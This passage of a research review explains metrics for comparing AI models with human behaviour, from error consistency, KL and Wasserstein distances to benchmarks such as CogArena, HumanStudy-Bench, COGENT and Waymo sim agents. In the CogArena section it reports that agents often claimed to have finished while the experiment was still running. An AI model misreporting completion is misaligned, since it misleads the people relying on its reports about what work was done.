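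Error consistency also doesn't measure whether the wrong answers match. If a person mistakes a bear's silhouette for a dog and a model calls it a truck, both are wrong, so the formula counts this as agreement. Klein and colleagues mention a variant by Shashwat Goel and others that compares the answers themselves.

### How uncertain the score is

Because $\kappa$ depends on a small number of errors, a few images can change it considerably. For a long time researchers reported it without confidence intervals. Klein and colleagues estimate the interval by bootstrapping. Many times over, they draw a new set of trials at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate $\kappa$. They then take the middle 95% of the values as the interval.

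In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in an influential 2021 comparison by Geirhos and others. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so it would be more than twice as wide for two observers compared on 80 pictures.

Klein and colleagues then reanalysed that comparison, which covered 52 models. They upheld its main conclusion that people's errors resemble one another's more than models' errors resemble people's. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbour's. Brain-Score is a public ranking of vision models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour. Any of the models it ranked second to tenth on this measure could have been second.

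They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. This conflicts with their suggestion that people should be right on half the images, so a researcher has to choose between a narrower interval and a $\kappa$ that is easier to interpret.

### Comparing whole distributions

Match rates and error consistency reduce people's answers to a majority view or to whether each answer was correct. When people disagree for good reasons, a researcher may want to know whether a model's answers split in the same proportions as theirs.

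The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of the difference:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are identical. If people split 60/40 and the model splits 90/10, it is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31$$

nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the model's neglect of the minority answer. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses KL divergence as its main measure for this reason, since it is concerned with models that leave out views held by a sizeable part of a country's population.

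KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the human and model distributions here changes the value from 0.31 to 0.23, so a report has to state which distribution comes first.

The divergence is also infinite if some people gave an answer that the model never gives. This happens often, because a researcher may draw only fifty answers from a model. Saxena and colleagues avoid the problem by mixing every distribution with 1% of a uniform one, in which all options are equally likely. A model that always gives the majority answer to the 60/40 question then has a divergence of 1.45. With 0.1% instead of 1%, the divergence would be 2.37. The model's behaviour is identical in both cases, so scores are comparable only if the researchers treated zeros in the same way.

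Total variation distance avoids infinities. It is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match:

$$TV(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k-q_k|.$$

For 60/40 and 90/10 it is 0.3.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the options. Suppose 60% of a film's viewers give it five stars and 40% give it four. Two models also give five stars 60% of the time, but the rest of the time Model A gives three stars and Model B gives one. Both have a total variation distance of 0.4 and an infinite KL divergence, although Model A's ratings are closer to the viewers'.

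The Wasserstein distance separates them. It measures how far answers have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If $F_p(k)$ is the share of people who give $k$ stars or fewer, and $F_q(k)$ is the model's share, then

$$W_1(p,q) = \sum_k |F_p(k)-F_q(k)|.$$

For Model A, 40% of the ratings have to move by one star, a distance of 0.4, while for Model B, 40% have to move by three stars, a distance of 1.2. (Many researchers divide by the length of the scale, which gives 0.1 and 0.3 here.) *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) prefers this measure for survey questions on similar grounds, because "agree" is closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" is.

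The Wasserstein distance only makes sense if the options have a meaningful order and spacing, which names of objects or political parties lack. It can also score a middling answer too favourably. If half of a film's viewers give it one star and half give it five, a model that always gives three stars agrees with none of the viewers, yet its distance of 2 is the same as that of a model that always gives five and agrees with half of them.

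### Where the model's distribution comes from

Researchers can obtain a model's distribution by having it answer many times as an individual and counting the answers, or by asking it what percentage of people would choose each option. The choice of method affects the score. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tried both on 59 questions about the economy from an American survey. The post-trained version of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, had an average total variation distance of 0.21 when it estimated the percentages and 0.46 when it answered as individual people.

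Spreading the answers evenly over all options would have given 0.27. The same model therefore did better than this baseline when forecasting opinion, but much worse when simulating respondents. A company that wants to talk to simulated customers should score the individual answers, because good percentages would be weak evidence about the conversations.

A model can match the distribution of human answers to each question perfectly and still misrepresent how each person's answers go together. Suppose half of all people like both coffee and tea, and the other half like neither. A model that decides at random, independently for each drink, would match the 50/50 split on both questions, but half of its simulated people would like exactly one of the two drinks, which nobody in the real population does.

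### Predicting each response

A stricter test is to predict what a particular person did on a particular trial. Binz and colleagues do this with the experiments in Psych-201. The model receives the transcript of a session up to some point, including the instructions and the person's earlier responses, and assigns a probability to each possible next response. Its score is the average negative log-likelihood of what people actually did:

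$$NLL = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln q_i(h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the response on trial $i$ and $q_i(h_i)$ is the probability the model gave it. Lower is better.

This score is closely related to KL divergence. If people split 60/40 on a question and the model gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, its average is

$$-0.6\ln 0.9 - 0.4\ln 0.1 = 0.98.$$

A model that gave the true probabilities would score 0.67, which is the entropy of the human answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are. The difference, 0.31, is the KL divergence from before. Across many people who answer the same question, negative log-likelihood is therefore the divergence plus a fixed amount, the entropy, which no model can remove unless it has more information about each person.

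A record of earlier trials can supply that knowledge. In a hypothetical ten-round game, 60% of players always press the left key and 40% always press the right. A model that predicts 60/40 on every round scores 0.67. A model that is given the first press and then assigns the same key a 95% probability scores 0.67 on the first round and 0.05 on each of the others, for an average of 0.11. The two models could produce the same overall proportion of left and right presses, so comparing distributions might not distinguish them.

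Trial-by-trial prediction also works where comparing distributions is impossible. In a card game lasting 80 rounds, hardly any two players have the same history of wins and losses by the end, so a researcher can't group people in the same situation and count their answers. The model can still predict each player's next card.

The best model that Binz and colleagues tested averaged 1.557 on Psych-201, which means it gave a typical human response a probability of about 21%. That would be poor for a choice between two keys but might be excellent for a choice among a hundred words. The score is therefore hard to interpret by itself, but it is useful for comparing models on the same data.

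Confident misses add a lot to the sum. A response to which the model assigned a 1% probability adds 4.6, and one to which it assigned 0.1% adds 6.9. These large penalties matter because some people don't pay attention. Saxena and colleagues use a field experiment in which applicants for call-centre work chose between two job offers. The economists who ran it estimated that 25% to 30% of applicants chose at random, because so many picked the less flexible job even when it paid $5 an hour less.

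Suppose that 30% of applicants choose between two jobs at random and the rest take the better one, so 15% end up with the worse one. A model that gives the better job a 99% probability is nearly perfect for the attentive applicants, but its average log loss is 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 for a coin toss. Saxena and colleagues removed the estimated inattention before they compared models with people. Leaving it in tests whether the model reproduces carelessness as well as preferences, which may be right for simulating an online survey but not for studying what people want from a job.

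A model may score poorly because it favours the wrong answers or because it favours the right ones too strongly, and the match rate helps to distinguish these causes. In the 60/40 example, the model that gives 90/10 has a worse likelihood than it should, although its favourite answer is also people's favourite. When Binz and colleagues found worse likelihoods after post-training, they checked how often the models' top prediction was the human response. This match rate had fallen too, so overconfidence could not be the only cause.

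### Correlation and noise

Another way to compare errors is to test whether the same items are difficult for people and for a model. Bai and colleagues did this by correlating people's and networks' success across trials.

Testing only a small group of people lowers this correlation. If 70% of all people would get a trial right, only about 27% of random groups of ten will contain exactly seven people who do. Even a model that predicted the true percentages exactly would not correlate perfectly with the results from ten people.

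Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, corrected for this noise with the formula

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\rho_{mh}}{\sqrt{\rho_{mm}\,\rho_{hh}}}.$$

Here $\rho_{mh}$ is the raw correlation between the model's responses and people's. To find $\rho_{hh}$, the reliability of the human data, the researcher splits the people into two random halves, averages the responses in each half and correlates the two sets of averages. The same procedure on repeated runs of the model gives its reliability, $\rho_{mm}$. If the raw correlation is 0.45 and the two reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is $0.45/\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.6} = 0.61$.

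The correction becomes unstable when the human data are unreliable. Suppose the raw correlation is 0.3 and the model's reliability is 0.9. If the human reliability is 0.1, the corrected correlation is 1.0, but if it is 0.2, the corrected correlation is 0.71. With few participants, a researcher can easily mistake one of these reliabilities for the other. Corrected values can also exceed 1. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, which compares brain responses to pictures, the median corrected correlation between people was 1.01 in one region.

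Correcting for the model's own noise may also overstate its agreement with human answers. Someone who asks a chatbot a question gets a single answer, including any random variation, not the average of many runs. Bai and colleagues reported the raw correlation alongside the human reliability, 0.787.

A correlation, corrected or not, does not measure the overall level of performance. If people get three items right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and a model gets them right 50%, 40% and 30% of the time, the correlation is 1. The same items are hard for both, but the model is 40 percentage points less accurate on each.

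### The human ceiling

A raw agreement score is hard to interpret without the human ceiling, which is the agreement that people reach among themselves. In the silhouette test, GPT-5.5's error consistency of 0.51 would look mediocre on a scale that ends at 1 if we didn't know that two people average only 0.49 with each other. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues that distances between distributions have the same problem, because nobody can tell whether a given value is large without a baseline.

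Ceilings vary widely from test to test. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) compares vision models with people on several benchmarks. The ceiling is an error consistency of about 0.39 on one benchmark and 83% agreement on another, where people choose which of two distorted pictures looks more like an original. A third benchmark scores predictions of how people label small photographs. Separate groups of people reach 0.55 nats on this benchmark, where a lower score is better.

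Adding a chance baseline makes the scale more informative. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares how people and models label political speeches. The total variation distance was 0.45 between two groups of people and 0.75 between people and a randomised model. GPT-5's distance from people was 0.57, which is $(0.75-0.57)/(0.75-0.45) = 60\%$ of the way from random labels to human agreement.

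Researchers calculate the ceiling in several ways. One method compares each person with the average of the whole group, which gives too high a value because the average includes that person's own answers. If ten people answered entirely at random, each would still correlate at about 0.32 with the group average. Leaving the person out of the average brings the expected correlation in that example down to 0, but the remaining nine people estimate the true average slightly less well than ten would. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) uses the two values as upper and lower bounds.

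A model can score above the human ceiling because when two people are compared, both add noise, whereas a model may add none. If people split 60/40 on every question, two random people agree $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while a system that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time.

If two halves of a human group correlate at 0.6, a model that predicted everyone's true tendencies without noise would correlate at $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ with either half. A raw score of 0.45 is 75% of 0.6 but only 58% of 0.77, so anyone reporting a model's score as a percentage of the human ceiling needs to specify which ceiling they used.

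Athreya and Malladi checked for a similar problem in the silhouette test, where they had scored models against the whole panel but calculated the ceiling from pairs of people. Scoring each person against the other nine gave 0.487 instead of 0.489, so the method made almost no difference. Individual people scored from 0.31 to 0.62. The best models scored from 0.54 to 0.59, above the average person but within the human range.

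The ceiling is itself an estimate. In brain research, *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) examined four common methods for estimating it and found that they underestimate it in different circumstances. A model measured against a ceiling that is too low looks closer to the best possible score than it is. A ceiling can also be low because the experimenters recruited too few people or gave confusing instructions, in which case better human data would raise it.

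### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what the model is for and which data are available.

| Question | Measure | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will most people answer? | Match with the most common answer | A reliable majority answer for each item | Favours a system that never varies |
| Does the system fail on the same items as people? | Error consistency | Correct answers, similar accuracies and preferably 1,000 trials | Ignores which wrong answer each observer gave |
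| Do answers divide as people's do? | Total variation, or KL divergence if minority answers matter most | Many people per item | Ignores the order of the options; KL depends on the treatment of zeros |
| Are ratings spread along a scale as people's are? | Wasserstein distance | Many people per item and meaningful steps between options | Can favour a middling answer that nobody gives |
| What will this person do next? | Negative log-likelihood | Individual records and the model's probabilities | A few careless people can change the result |
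| Does the system find the same items hard, allowing for small samples? | Noise-corrected correlation | Enough people to split into halves | Ignores overall accuracy and is unstable with noisy data |

Different measures sometimes give similar results. Across the models that Bai and colleagues tested, error consistency and the raw correlation with people were themselves correlated at 0.94.

They can also rank two systems in opposite orders. In the earlier film example, 60% of viewers give five stars and 40% give four. Model B gives five stars 60% of the time and one star 40%. A new model, Model C, gives four stars 90% of the time and five stars 10%.

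| | Total variation | Wasserstein | Share of five-star ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 0 | 0 | 60% | 4.6 |
| Model B | **0.4** | 1.2 | 60% | 3.4 |
| Model C | 0.5 | **0.5** | 10% | 4.1 |

Model B scores better on total variation, and Model C scores better on Wasserstein distance. A cinema that wants to know how many people will love the film should use Model B, while a website that displays average ratings should use Model C.

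In Grief-Albert and colleagues' results, total variation distance and Wasserstein distance gave opposite rankings for two base models. When the models answered the survey questions as individuals, Qwen3-14B was closer to people than the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by total variation distance (0.263 against 0.274) but further from them by Wasserstein distance (0.457 against 0.443). These differences are small and might not hold for a different set of questions.

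Saxena and colleagues found a larger conflict when they compared language models with decision models, a new kind of system that returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. In a group of economic games, the leading decision models were closer to the spread of people's choices in 79 of 80 comparisons. The language models did better on the Turing test, where typical choices score higher. An economist would therefore prefer the decision models for simulating a varied population and the language models for predicting the typical player's move. Because a developer could call either kind more human-like by publishing only the more favourable score, researchers should name their measure and its intended use before they see the results.

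## Testing for human patterns of behaviour

People rarely name the wrong ink colour in the Stroop task, so a model that always names the right one would match them on almost every trial. But the match rate would not measure how much a conflicting word slows people down, which is what psychologists mainly use the task to study.

Comparing response times trial by trial doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people take 0.7 seconds when a word matches its ink colour and 0.8 seconds when the two conflict. Model A takes 0.75 seconds on every trial. Model B takes 7 seconds when they match and 8 seconds when they conflict. Model A's times are much closer to people's, but only Model B, like people, is slower when word and ink colour conflict.

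A behavioural signature is a pattern across trials that people reliably show in a given task. In the Stroop task, for example, people respond more slowly on conflicting trials and after making an error, and a conflict delays them less if the previous trial also contained one. To find these patterns, a researcher has to sort the trials by condition and compare the groups. Signatures are therefore a natural test of adaptive behaviour, since an agent adapts only if it acts differently when its circumstances change.

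### How CogArena scores a session

*CogArena* tests for signatures in ten experiments that AI agents complete in a web browser. Agents search a grid for valuable tiles, choose between safe and risky gambles, play repeated games, recall word pairs, recognise pictures, judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, pick out phishing emails, forage, combine elements to discover new ones, and decide whom to save in moral dilemmas. Each experiment has between 16 and 200 trials.

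Each session gets up to three scores between 0 and 1. The completion score is the share of five checks the session passes, such as whether the agent did at least 80% of the trials and reached the end. The accuracy score compares the agent's results with those of people in the original studies. An agent that does as well as the average participant scores 0.5, and one that does better scores more. The moral dilemmas and the gambles have no accuracy score, because they measure preferences.

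The signature score depends on 39 signatures, about four per experiment. For each, the researchers specified a statistical test and the direction of the human effect in advance. A signature scores 1 if the agent shows a statistically significant effect in the human direction, 0.5 if the effect is in that direction but not significant, and 0 otherwise.

In the foraging task, for example, people stay in a patch longer when travel to the next one takes longer, which is optimal under the marginal value theorem. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions to stay or leave when travel is short and 40 when it is long, and it stays on 30 of the 40 short-travel decisions.

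| Decisions to stay when travel is costly | Result of the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | Right direction, p = 0.01 | 1 |
| 36 of 40 | Right direction, p = 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 30 of 40 or fewer | No effect in the right direction | 0 |

The session's signature score is a weighted average in which signatures central to the task count more. It leaves out any signature the session has too little data to test, for instance because the agent stopped early.

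The overall score, out of 100, gives completion a weight of 0.15, accuracy 0.35 and signatures 0.50. An agent that finishes the experiment and scores 0.4 for accuracy and 0.6 for signatures would get $15 + 14 + 30 = 59$. These weights are a matter of judgment, but the ranking of the tested models stayed the same under three alternative sets of weights.

To measure what chance alone would score, the researchers ran a program that presses random valid keys. Over 100 sessions, it averaged 0.184 for signatures, because random choices sometimes tend in the same direction as human ones. Its overall score was 31, about half of which came simply from finishing.

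### What the models reproduced

The researchers tested four inexpensive models, from Google, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and OpenAI. Each model did each experiment ten times, for a total of 400 sessions. Only 167 sessions passed every completion check. In most of the others, the agent said it had finished while the experiment was still running.

Of the 400 sessions, 276 had enough data to test at least half of the signatures by weight. Their mean signature score was 0.490, well above the floor of 0.184. The mean over all 400 sessions was 0.365, counting sessions with no testable signatures as 0. Even the sessions that passed every completion check showed only 40% of the human signatures they had enough data to test.

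The averages hide large differences between signatures. In the moral dilemmas, agents preferred to save the larger group in every testable session. They distinguished phishing from genuine emails in 90% of testable sessions. But in the 32 testable foraging sessions, they never stayed longer when travel was costly. They failed to adapt, choosing to stay in 96% of all foraging decisions and picking from nearly empty patches whatever the cost of leaving. Every model scored lower overall on this task than the random program.

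Some other failures probably come from the test setup. People respond faster when more of the dots in a cloud move the same way, but no agent did in 21 testable sessions. The agents received still screenshots, which don't show motion, so this result is weak evidence of how they would judge dots they could see moving.

Results also varied considerably between repeated sessions. For 28 of the 40 combinations of model and experiment, the signature score was zero in some sessions and above zero in others. This variation makes it hard to interpret the single run of a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 0.656. It scored 0.636 on foraging, compared with 0.166 for the four cheaper models, so stronger models may not fail at foraging as the cheaper ones did. However, it beat the best of the cheaper models on only four of the ten experiments.

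*CogArena* acknowledges further limits. No people have yet completed these versions of the experiments, so the human standards come from earlier studies with somewhat different tasks. This affects the accuracy scores more than the signatures, because a change of design is more likely to alter the size of an effect than its direction. All the models used the same browser software, so the scores describe each model together with that software. Some tests are also very short. The moral dilemmas include six trials on whether the agent prefers to save people who are obeying the law, but it would take about fifty to reliably detect a preference of the usual human strength, so an agent could share the preference and still fail the test.

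### Capacities and biases

The researchers divide signatures into capacities and biases. A capacity is a pattern that a normative model (a theory of the best way to do the task) also predicts, such as staying longer when travel takes more time or effort. A bias is a pattern that departs from the normative model, or a preference that no normative standard covers, such as preferring to save the young.

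The same game can involve both a capacity and a bias. In one of the experiments, the agent plays 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always copies the agent's previous move. The agent earns the most by cooperating in every round except the last, so cooperating after the opponent has cooperated is a capacity. People also tend to retaliate after the opponent defects, which is a bias because returning to cooperation at once would earn more.

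Agents showed capacities in 31% of testable cases and biases in 66%. Response times explain only a little of this difference, since excluding the signatures that concern response times raises the figure for capacities only to 36%.

The contrast is less general than it looks. Only six of the 39 signatures are biases, and four of those come from the moral dilemmas. Only one session had enough data to test for retaliation, so nearly all the evidence on biases comes from the dilemmas and the gambles. The share of sessions that showed the human pattern also varied widely within the dilemmas, from 20 of 20 for saving more people to 3 of 17 for saving the law-abiding. The dilemmas are in text, which may suit language models better than grids and moving dots do. Agents also did well at recognising phishing emails, a capacity they can show by reading. The contrast may therefore have as much to do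 with the tasks as with the kind of signature.

The distinction matters for any criterion of adaptive behaviour, even if the gap turns out to be smaller. A combined signature score rewards an agent for slowing down in fog and for glancing at a phone, as long as people do both. If success means agreement with adaptive behaviour, only the capacities should count towards it. On that reading, the cheaper models' average of 0.490 is too flattering, because their biases raised it. (For the same reason, questions about common preferences are a poor way to screen AI agents out of online studies.)

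Capacities alone, though, cannot show that an agent is human-like, since an agent that did every task perfectly would have all of them. In the earlier berry-patch example, the ideal forager and people who always stay one step too long both show the capacity, and only the extra step distinguishes them. Scoring capacities and human patterns of behaviour separately would let a researcher see whether an agent adapts and whether it adapts as people do.

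The labels also depend on the normative model. If walking between patches is tiring, the extra step could be part of the best policy, and overstaying would count as a capacity. The classification should therefore come before the results. *CogArena* stores each signature's label in the task specification, with a written reason for every bias.

### Reaching the same conclusions as a human study

Many findings in social science concern differences between groups. If half of the participants read one version of a question and half read another, the effect of the wording appears only when a researcher compares the two halves. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests for such effects by repeating 12 published experiments with language models as the participants. It uses as many simulated participants as the original studies had people, and applies the original statistical tests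 to the answers. The experiments cover subjects such as framing, trust and first impressions.

The Probability Alignment Score measures whether the human and simulated data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. Let $\pi_h$ be the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and $\pi_a$ the same probability given the simulated data, both starting from even odds. In its simplest form, the score for one test is

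$$A = \pi_h\pi_a + (1-\pi_h)(1-\pi_a).$$

If an effect is 99% probable given the human data and 10% probable given the simulated data, the score is $0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.11$. If the human data are inconclusive, with $\pi_h = 0.5$, the score is 0.5 whatever the simulated data show, so a model isn't penalised for failing to reproduce noise. The full version also gives a score near 0 to a clear effect in the wrong direction.

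A model can reach the right conclusion but greatly exaggerate the effect. The Effect Consistency Score therefore compares the sizes of the effects:

$$ECS = \rho \times \frac{2 s_h s_a}{(m_h-m_a)^2 + s_h^2 + s_a^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between human and simulated effect sizes. The fraction compares the means $m$ and standard deviations $s$ of the two sets, and is 1 when both match. Suppose three effects have sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in people.

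| | Simulated effects | Correlation | Fraction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2, 5, 8 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model A gets the order of the effects right but makes each one ten times too large. Model B produces effects of realistic size, but two of them appear in the wrong experiments.

Liu and colleagues tested ten models with four kinds of instructions: no identity, a request to act as a human participant, demographic details such as age and occupation, or those details plus a life story. The best Probability Alignment Score was 0.531, for Gemini 3 Flash with demographic details. The best Effect Consistency Score was 0.265, for Claude Haiku 4.5 with only the request to act as a participant. This is far below the score of about 0.93 that a perfect simulation would get on effect sizes, given the sampling noise in the human results.

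Most of the shortfall was like Model B's. The correlation never exceeded 0.31, although for some simulations the fraction was close to 1. The simulated effects could have a realistic average size, but the effects that were large in people were often not large in the simulation. This is a serious weakness for a researcher who wants to use simulated participants to choose which interventions to try on real people.

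In this set of experiments, a model that exaggerated every effect could still get a good Probability Alignment Score, because Liu and colleagues chose effects that other researchers had replicated and the human data nearly always support an effect. Adding some well-established null results would correct this.

Demographic details improved this score for nine of the ten models, but adding a life story made no consistent further difference. Drawing each answer from a randomly chosen model, one possible way to imitate a varied population, gave lower scores than using a typical single model. The models recognised most of these famous studies but didn't reproduce the results, perhaps because they predicted a typical participant's answers and missed the variety of a real group. The original samples were Western and the experiments date from 1946 to 2007, so the scores are weaker evidence about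 simulations of other populations.

### The route to a goal

Computer users can reach the same result in different ways, such as closing a window by clicking the cross in the corner or by pressing Alt+F4. A designer who wants to know whether people will find a button needs a simulated user that takes realistic steps, including unnecessary ones.

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated user, also called COGENT, with separate components for noticing things on the screen, remembering, interpreting the situation and choosing an action. The researchers compared it with the same language model simply told to behave like a human user. Both attempted 43 tasks in Windows, for which the researchers had 339 recordings of successful attempts by people.

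To compare routes, Chi and colleagues turned each recording into a sequence of action types, such as click, scroll or text entry. They cut the longer sequence to the length of the shorter and counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to make the two identical. The distance is this count divided by the length of the shorter sequence. For example, suppose a person clicks, types, presses a key, clicks and scrolls, while an agent clicks, types, clicks and clicks. Cutting the scroll leaves four actions in each sequence, and replacing the key press with a click makes them match, so the distance is $1/4 = 0.25$.

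COGENT's average distance from people was 0.511, compared with 0.612 for the model with simple instructions. People's average distance from one another was 0.344. The researchers then divided each agent's distance from people on each task by the distance between people on that task, so a value of 1 means that an agent differs from people as much as people differ from one another. The resulting ratios averaged 2.020 for COGENT and 2.153 for the model with simple instructions, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

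Dividing an agent's distance from people by people's distance from one another gives more weight to tasks that people do in nearly the same way. Suppose the agent's distance from people is 0.5 on each of two tasks, and people's distance from one another is 0.1 on the first and 0.6 on the second. The ratios are 5 and 0.83, so the first task dominates the average. This seems reasonable, since an unusual route is more informative when everybody else takes the same one. But the division also makes the average sensitive to small errors in the human distances.

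COGENT also makes more calls to the language model than the simpler agent. When Chi and colleagues let the simpler agent propose five actions at each step and choose one by majority vote, its distance fell to 0.532 before division and 1.890 after, neither significantly different from COGENT's. Extra computation may therefore explain much of the improvement in the sequences, though COGENT still used the different types of action in proportions closer to those of humans.

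As the researchers point out, the distance measure is flawed because it ignores everything after the shorter sequence ends. An agent that clicks once and stops therefore has a distance of 0 from anyone who began with a click. This matters because COGENT averaged about 19 actions per task, compared with about 30 for people, and completed only 24 of the 43 tasks. The measure also treats a click on "Save" and a click on "Delete" as the same action.

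In another test, Chi and colleagues separated competence from human likeness more directly. They showed agents screens from recorded sessions and had them predict the person's next action. For 82 of these decisions, the data listed several actions that would have worked. COGENT and an agent not told to imitate a person each chose a workable action 61% of the time. Among those workable choices, COGENT's matched the person's 32% of the time, compared with 18% for the other agent. With only 50 workable choices per agent, the difference could be due to chance, but a larger test of this kind would show whether an agent is human-like as well as capable.

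### Simulated traffic

Developers of self-driving cars test their software in simulated traffic, where the other road users have to behave like real ones. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition to build such traffic. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) define realism as matching the distribution of behaviour in recorded driving, so the explicit standard is likeness to human behaviour.

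An entrant receives a map and 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic, and simulates the next 8 seconds 32 times. The organisers compare the simulations on nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road, with what happened in the recording. For each measurement, they make a histogram of the simulated values and use it to estimate the probability of the recorded values. The realism score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with double weight for collisions and leaving the road.

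Simulated road users that moved at random scored 0.155, and those that kept their last speed and direction scored 0.287. The best entry in 2023 scored 0.645. An exact copy of the recorded traffic scored 0.722, not 1, because the score treats the moments of a journey as interchangeable and so doesn't fully reward perfect timing.

A low collision rate would be a poor substitute for this score, because cars could achieve it by never moving. Montali and colleagues add that real traffic includes distracted drivers and near misses. Several entrants designed their systems to avoid collisions, which may have removed some of the behaviour that a self-driving car has to cope with.

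The top score for copied traffic shows that simulated traffic can resemble human driving without adapting as people do. Copied drivers follow their recorded paths whatever happens, so if the self-driving car brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the driver behind may run into it. The competition prevents copying by hiding the recordings and requiring simulated drivers to respond to the changing scene. However, entrants also simulate the self-driving car, so the score doesn't show how their traffic would react to a car that someone else controls. A test of adaptive behaviour would change what the car does and check whether the other drivers adjust as people would.

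Later studies describe other limits. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the official score covers only selected road users, so strange behaviour by others may go unnoticed. Engineers may also want simulated drivers who are faster or more careful than average. In *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) built a simulator with controls for such traits. They say the imitation models ranked above it lack these controls. Scores from different years are also hard to compare, because the organisers have changed the weights and added a measure of traffic-light violations (*RLFTSim*, 2026).

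Driving programs can also rank differently on realism than on safety. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving programs by self-play, in which a program practises among copies of itself. The only rewards were for reaching a destination and avoiding crashes. Some versions also had to stay close to a model of human driving trained on 10 minutes to 30 hours of recordings. The researchers compared these programs with SMART, which had learned to imitate 52 days of recorded driving.

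| Program | Realism score | Trips with a collision | Trips with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.755 | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human driving | 0.725 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 2.7% | 2.1% |

SMART was the most realistic but collided most often, although fewer of its collisions were its own fault than with self-play alone. Some collisions were unavoidable because the other cars replayed recordings and could not react. With self-play alone, the program drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing its trips in 38 time steps on average. Adding thirty minutes of human recordings made it safer and more realistic. It kept a greater distance, gave way at junctions and took 64 steps on average. Cornelisse and colleagues relate this to Simon's idea of satisficing, because human drivers want to arrive on time but don't usually try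 to arrive as early as possible.

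## Whether more accurate models behave more like people

A model that fails at a task rarely resembles people who can do it. In the silhouette experiment, people named 72% of the pictures correctly, while the two least accurate of the 45 models named 36% and 39%. These two also had the lowest error consistency with people, at 0.17 and 0.19. Models this weak would probably become more human-like by getting better at the task. It's less clear what happens once a model is as good as people or better, and the evidence differs between vision, language and games.

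### Vision models that outperform people

Athreya and Malladi found that 34 of the 45 models named more silhouettes correctly than the average person. Only four of the 34 (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5) reached the human ceiling of 0.49 for error consistency. The median score of the other 30 was 78% of the ceiling.

Across all 45 models, accuracy only weakly predicted error consistency. The more accurate model had the lower error consistency in 37% of pairs, compared with about 50% if the two measures were unrelated.

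The cap that high accuracy puts on error consistency doesn't explain all the low scores. SigLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, named 84% of the silhouettes correctly, so its error consistency with a person who is right 72% of the time could be at most 0.66, but it was only 0.37. CLIP, an older model of the same type, was right less often (75%) but scored higher, at 0.45.

Newer models were not reliably more human-like than older ones. Successive versions of Claude Opus, from 4.5 to 4.8, scored 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 and 0.39. Some of this variation must be chance, since there were only 80 pictures, but the scores show no steady trend. OpenAI's models varied just as much on another test, which involved picking the odd one out of three coloured marks. GPT-5 made the human choice 73% of the time, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did so 45% to 49% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so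 74% of the time. A model's rank on one test was also a poor predictor of its rank on another. The rank correlations between the four tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, so it makes little sense to ask whether accurate models are more human-like without naming a task.

Vision models used to handle distorted photographs badly. Models trained on huge collections of web images now do well on blurred or grainy pictures, but those collections may include many such pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds a photograph out of small tiles of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. Nineteen people sorted the distorted photographs into 16 categories in 11,400 laboratory trials. The best of 58 models were about as accurate as the best people on three of the distortions and far more accurate on the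 other three.

The models' error consistency with people ranged from 0 to 0.4. An earlier study had found the same range for older models and different pictures, so Li and colleagues concluded that the gains in accuracy had not made models more human-like. They also described better performance on these pictures as a sign of less human-like vision. The range alone doesn't support this claim, because it doesn't show whether the most accurate models made errors more or less like people's.

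### Changing only what a network learns

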